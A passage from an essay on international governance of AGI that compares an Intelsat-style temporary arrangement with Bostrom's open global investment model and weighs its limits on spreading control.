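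He also copies Intelsat in making the terms temporary, with a new arrangement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat while it still needed other countries to use the system and host its ground stations, whereas a government that already controlled AGI might not need anyone's cooperation. Intelsat's votes also shifted away from the United States as other countries used the system more, which would not happen with votes based on investment.

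### Bostrom's open investment model

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis pointed towards a strong global authority, but he has since suggested a much looser arrangement for AGI. "Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI" (2025) describes a model in which one or more companies build AGI under rules set by the government of the country where they work, and investors from around the world can buy shares. The model needs no new international body to own the technology or vote on its use. It could begin sooner than a treaty project because company law, stock exchanges and courts already exist.

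Foreign shareholders would gain if the leading company did well, which would give them less reason to sabotage it or back a reckless competitor. The host country would attract capital. Companies would prefer this arrangement to a government takeover, and their support matters a great deal when they own the models.

But shares spread wealth better than they spread control. At Alphabet and Meta, special shares let the founders outvote everybody else. The poorest half of humanity owns about 2 per cent of the world's private wealth, according to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, so it could buy very few shares. Governments could hold shares on their citizens' behalf, but the host government would still write the safety rules, and could seize the company or cancel foreigners' rights if AGI became valuable enough. American law already allows the president to block foreign investments on national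 security grounds. He would be most likely to block Chinese investors, whose stake would do most to calm a race.
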